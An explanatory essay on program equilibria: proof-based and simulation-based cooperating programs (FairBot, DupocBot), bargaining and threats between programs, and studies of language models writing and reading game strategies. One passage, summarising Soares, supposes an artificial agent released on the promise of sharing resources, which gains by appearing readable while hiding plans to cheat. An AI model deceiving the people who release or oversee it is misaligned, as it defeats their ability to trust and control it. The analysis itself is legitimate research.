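Newcomb's problem as Nozick posed it happens once, so a learner facing a new predictor has to rely on experience with other problems, and its choice can depend on which ones it uses. If it has faced one predictor that ran its code and another that read its maker's name, and both were right 90% of the time, one-boxing will have had the higher average payoff with the first and two-boxing with the second. To choose, the learner has to judge which of the two the new predictor resembles.

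In some problems, a program learns from its payoffs too late or not at all. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker problem can't find out by trial and error that drivers abandon people who won't pay, because the first such trial may kill her. In counterfactual mugging, a learner that scores its actions after the coin lands tails records a loss of $100 for paying and nothing for refusing. To learn that paying is worthwhile, it must score whole policies and count the rounds that came up heads.

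Learners also have little data about policies far from those they have tried. The predictor that fills the box whenever p exceeds one half always leaves it empty below one half, where the average payoff is 1,000 × (1 − p). A learner that starts at p = 0.2 and compares only nearby policies gets more from lower values, so it keeps lowering p and moves further from the policies that earn the million. It would have to try a value above one half to detect the jump in payoff.

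Nozick's own rule is worse for a learner, because under it the predictor leaves the box empty for any agent that chooses at random. If the predictor counts experiments as random choices, a learner that experiments in even one round in a million will find the box empty every round. It will average $0 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing. To get the million, it would have to one-box every time, and its past payoffs give it no reason to do that.

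## Programs that read one another

A learner needs many rounds with a predictor before it can learn anything from its payoffs. Two programs that can read each other's source code need only one round, because each can act as the other's predictor, trying to work out the other's move before making its own.

Game theorists study this case with program games, in which each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other player's source code and returns an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs as usual. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. McAfee, Howard and Danielson had explored similar ideas before him, McAfee as early as 1984. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a program that never halts can count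 as defecting, and a program can refer to its own code even if it isn't given a copy.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma compares two texts:

```
def copy_bot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

Suppose both players submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2 with the payoffs used earlier. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ and the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, although it is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

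Text comparison can do much more than this. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes, Tennenholtz proved that any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, since a player can always defect.

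The comparison is weak because it depends on the programs' text rather than their behaviour. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes the program defect against an otherwise identical program. Two programmers who had the same idea but formatted it differently would get 1 each. A test for equivalent behaviour would be better, but no method can recognise every pair of equivalent programs.

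### Cooperating on a proof

A program can instead cooperate if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defect otherwise. Such a program is usually called FairBot. Mihály Bárász and others worked out this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a MIRI workshop.

FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a defector as long as its proof system is sound. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is short, and defects against one that always defects, because there is no proof of cooperation.

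When FairBot meets FairBot, each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does:

A ↔ PA proves B

B ↔ PA proves A

Both cooperating fits these two lines, and at first sight so does both defecting. Löb's theorem, which says that PA proves any statement X for which it can prove "if X is provable, then X", decides between them:

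1. Suppose PA proves "A and B".
2. Then PA proves B, so the first program finds a proof and cooperates. PA also proves A, so the second program cooperates.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. PA can check this reasoning itself, since it uses only the two lines above.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each program therefore finds its proof, and both cooperate, which gives both players the better outcome. The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same text, so they can differ in layout, comments or programming language. It relies on the same theorem that led an agent to take $5 and leave $10.

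This FairBot has no limit on its search, so against a defector it would search forever. A practical version looks only at proofs of up to k symbols. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study this version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* under the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot cooperates with its copy only if it finds a proof within this limit that a program exactly like it cooperates. Despite the apparent circularity, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists for large enough k, so the two programs cooperate. The proof can mention a search of length k by writing down the number k, without including a record of the search, which would make it far too long.

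The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions exchanged, although their rule sounds friendlier. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They noted that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. Because the proof system treats the two action names alike, the programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

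Sometimes nobody knows what a proof-based program will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. It cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove that the other program's search failed, but a proof that no proof of up to k symbols exists may itself need more than k symbols. Whether a short enough proof exists is tied to an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs.

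### Cooperating on a simulation

Proofs about large neural networks may be impossible to find in practice, but anyone with a copy of a network can run it. However, two programs that simulate each other never finish. In 2019, Oesterheld solved this problem with a program that cooperates with a small fixed probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

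Suppose ε is 0.1 and two of these programs play each other. The first draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.62, so it simulates the second. The simulated second program draws 0.35, so it simulates the first. That simulation draws 0.04, which is below 0.1, so it cooperates without running another simulation. The simulated second program copies that move, and the original first program then does the same. The second player's program makes its own draws and also cooperates. Such a chain of simulations ends with probability 1 and contains ten runs on average, counting the original program's.

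To see whether a player could exploit this program, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε at 0.1, the opponent's expected payoff is 1.2 if it always defects and 2 if it always cooperates. Always cooperating is the best reply whenever ε is below one half. This holds only if the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real match. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match and collect 3.

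With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. Each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below one half, so the simulations may multiply without end. Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help, because the program can't distinguish an opponent's unprovoked defection from punishment of the third player.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set a limit on the depth of its simulations before running any. The program reads a list of random numbers until it reaches one below ε, and the limit, T, is the count of numbers before that one. It then runs all the programs on shortened versions of the list, so no chain can be more than T levels deep. Each program can look back over several levels, as a player in a repeated game can look back over earlier rounds, and punish whichever program defected first. Storing finished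 simulations keeps the running time manageable.

If all the programs read the same random list, they can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. If each program has a private list, they cannot sustain some of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate, and a defector can take 14 unless both of the others hire a lawyer. Suppose one pirate's program defects three times in four, using a random number that stays the same in every simulation. The others can detect this only some of the time, and because their draws are independent, they often fail to hire lawyers together. The defecting pirate gets at least 10.65 on average, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes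 simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

### What the submitter causes

The players don't need a theory of acausal dependence for any of this. Submitting a program causes the other program to read it, which affects what the other program does. The player can therefore use the designer's calculation, with the opponent's program in place of the scanner. The submitted programs don't need the theory either. They compare texts, search for a proof or run a simulation, without calculating what would happen if they returned a different action.

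Suppose a player submits a program that uses CDT to choose its action during the match instead of following a fixed rule, and its opponent is DupocBot. The program reads DupocBot's code and finds that DupocBot will cooperate if a certain proof exists. The program's action cannot cause a proof to exist, so it treats DupocBot's move as fixed and defects. There is then no proof that the program cooperates, so DupocBot also defects and each player gets 1. The program is in the same position as an agent facing Newcomb's boxes when the predictor works by proof.

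A proof-searching agent does better, but it can prove a payoff for only one of its two actions. If the agent is an ordinary program that halts, PA can prove that whatever it returns is provable. PA can therefore prove that if the agent cooperates, a proof of its cooperation exists, and so an unlimited FairBot cooperates. PA can't prove that FairBot defects if the agent defects, because FairBot would still cooperate if PA were inconsistent and proved everything, and PA can't rule that out. The agent therefore has a proven payoff of 2 for cooperating and none for defecting, and its designer has to decide how it should treat an action with no proven payoff.

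Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the submitter's influence. Suppose that for any program a player might submit, there is another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. If this is true of both players, reading the programs makes no difference, and the pure program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. The condition holds, for example, for a player whose opponent tests programs on a list of sample inputs, because a program can pass every test and still defect in the real match if that match isn't on the list.

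When programs have only partial information about each other, whether they cooperate depends on how much they have. Duclaux and colleagues computed equilibria for eight programs that each receive a signal, in the form of a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with. When α was 0.8 and the signals reflected how programs behave, mutual defection was still the only equilibrium after 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity was removed. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When α was 0.5, removing 14% was enough, and when α was 1, cooperation required complete information. The percentages depend on the eight programs, but a sudden change would be expected if cooperation requires programs to notice defectors often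 enough to make defection unprofitable.

### Many equilibria, and who gets the larger share

A game in which cooperation is an equilibrium can have other equilibria too. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because a player who replaces one of them can't change what the other does. Duclaux and colleagues set the payoffs at 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got −1. When the eight programs had full access to each other's code, there were three groups of equilibria. Each player got 2 in the first group, 1.5 in the second, and 0 in the third.

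They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population of these eight programs reached full cooperation, and DupocBot was present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. These results are encouraging, but each program can only cooperate or defect against a given opponent, so none could hold out for a slightly larger share of the payoff.

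Programs that randomise can. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each, 1 each, or 3 and 0), suppose Ann's program defects 40% of the time if it recognises Bob's program, and always defects against anything else. Bob's program always cooperates if it recognises Ann's, and otherwise defects. The average payoffs are:

Ann: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4

Bob: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

If either player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1. So this unequal arrangement is a program equilibrium, and so is its mirror image, in which Bob gets 2.4. If each player submits the program that would give them the larger share, neither program recognises the other, and both players get 1.

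Threats create the same difficulty. In the earlier example, a researcher's virus would cost him and a trading program $150 million each unless the program paid him $100 million. Suppose he submits a program that releases the virus if it reads that the trader's program would refuse. If the trader's program pays, neither side gains by switching, since refusing would cost the trader another $50 million. Neither side gains by switching if the trader's program refuses and the researcher's never threatens, because a threat would then cost the researcher $150 million. Both outcomes are program equilibria, so the definition of program equilibrium doesn't determine whether blackmail succeeds.

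Timing does not settle it. If Ann submits her program first and Bob reads it before writing his, he does best to accept 1.2. Bob would therefore have preferred to commit even earlier to refusing anything below 2, as long as Ann could read that commitment before making hers. So each has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. If both rush to commit to large demands, both end up with 1.

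A program can effectively move first without acting earlier. A short program that makes a fixed demand is easy to analyse, and a more capable program that analyses it may find that its best reply is to give in. The agent that simulates its predictor loses the million in much the same way. Choosing a policy from early beliefs, as UDT does, doesn't solve the problem, because the choice still depends on beliefs about how other programs will respond to the policy. The bargaining game among Dai's open problems is an example of this problem.

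### Cooperation without generosity

An agent following FDT or UDT cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma when the other player's move depends on its own and cooperating gets it more. Against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects and gets 3. It also takes both of Newcomb's boxes if whoever filled them never examined it. Soares argues that people misunderstand this when they infer from the cooperation of programs like these that such agents would be kind to one another, or even to human beings.

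DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets only 2 when it could get more by defecting. Bárász and his co-authors designed another program, PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against a defector. PrudentBot can therefore exploit the program that always cooperates and still cooperate with FairBot. For FairBot, this check requires a proof that FairBot's search fails. PA can't prove that without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger system.

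Soares allows one exception. Suppose 10% of the players an agent meets are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. An agent that cooperates with rocks gets 2 from everyone. One that exploits them gets 3 from the rocks and 1 from the rest, or 1.2 on average. So the agent should cooperate with rocks, but only because most of the players it meets base their own choice on how it would treat a rock.

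He applies the argument to an artificial agent that wants something people don't. Some group of people has the power to release it, and they might hope to do so in return for half of the resources it will later control. Suppose they can't really follow its code, so they put the chance that it will keep the bargain at one half, and they release it because an expected quarter of the resources is better than nothing. An agent that intends to cheat looks the same to them, so it gets released just as often and keeps everything. The trade works only if the people's decision depends on what the agent would actually do later. The agent has some reason to make itself readable, but a stronger reason to appear readable while hiding its plans.

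This part of the argument is convincing, and the theorem about deviations that the opponent can't detect formalizes it. Soares also suspects that anyone who understood such an agent well enough to trade with it could build one that gave people what they wanted without any trade. That is less certain, since checking a design can be easier than producing one.

### Language models as authors and readers

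People have tried to run such games with arbitrary programs, but reading another program proved difficult. In a 2013 open tournament, the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recounts this and argues that language models change this because they can read code, or even prose, and judge what it will do.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models could read a program. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, judged 88% of them correctly when the class names and comments were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

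They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play one another. Each program received its opponent's code, and after each match the models could read the opposing program and rewrite their own, ten times in all. They told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs soon became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The programs analysed the opponent's code much more in the first match than in later ones.

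When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let the more successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting point. These experiments show that models can write working programs for such games, but they provide little evidence about program equilibrium, because each match lasted ten rounds, which lets a program reward and punish its opponent without reading any code.

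*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the opponent's code. Glass instead writes each strategy as a short document in plain English. In his game, one player divides a sum with another and may either share it equally or take it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the divider does. Among nine strategies, "share if and only if the other would share with me" scored highest. It shared with every strategy except the one that always takes.

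When two such strategies meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their instructions, as with the two FairBots. Glass notes that no finite chain of reasoning about what the other would do selects between them. In his tournament the language model chose sharing, but without a proof like Löb's to support the choice. Two of the other strategies took from each other. One took from anyone who shared with exploiters, and the other took from anyone who mistreated unconditional sharers, so each took from the other for following its own rule.

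A program may know even less about its opponent, such as only how similar the two are. Most of the nine language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when told that their partner was very similar, and the study proposes a formal account of this behaviour. Suppose that if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise stays as it was. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who considers defecting expects

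b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than 2 when b exceeds one half, the same threshold that the builder of an FDT graph needed. Kundu and colleagues present the account as a description of the models and leave open whether it is rational.

The score also has to measure something relevant, and the models mostly failed to take this into account. In a follow-up, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test the similarity score came from. Seven of the tests were published benchmarks on subjects such as moral choices, personality and expert knowledge, one was a purpose-built test of cooperation, and two compared random coin tosses or die rolls. The choice of test made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally recognised the random scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively,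 when a random score was 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also computed real scores from four of the benchmarks and had the models play each other. The payoff was 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. With scores based on how often two models gave the same answers, the average payoff was about 1.7 for the moral and personality tests, but only 1.02 for a very hard knowledge test on which the models' answers differed. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations on the knowledge test and judged how similar they were, they rated themselves much more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. High scores produced much less cooperation in games with more than two players than in two-player games.

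A model that cooperates because of a high score is relying on whoever supplied the score. If a score based on coin tosses is enough to make the model cooperate, a partner can invent a high score, defect and take the larger payoff.
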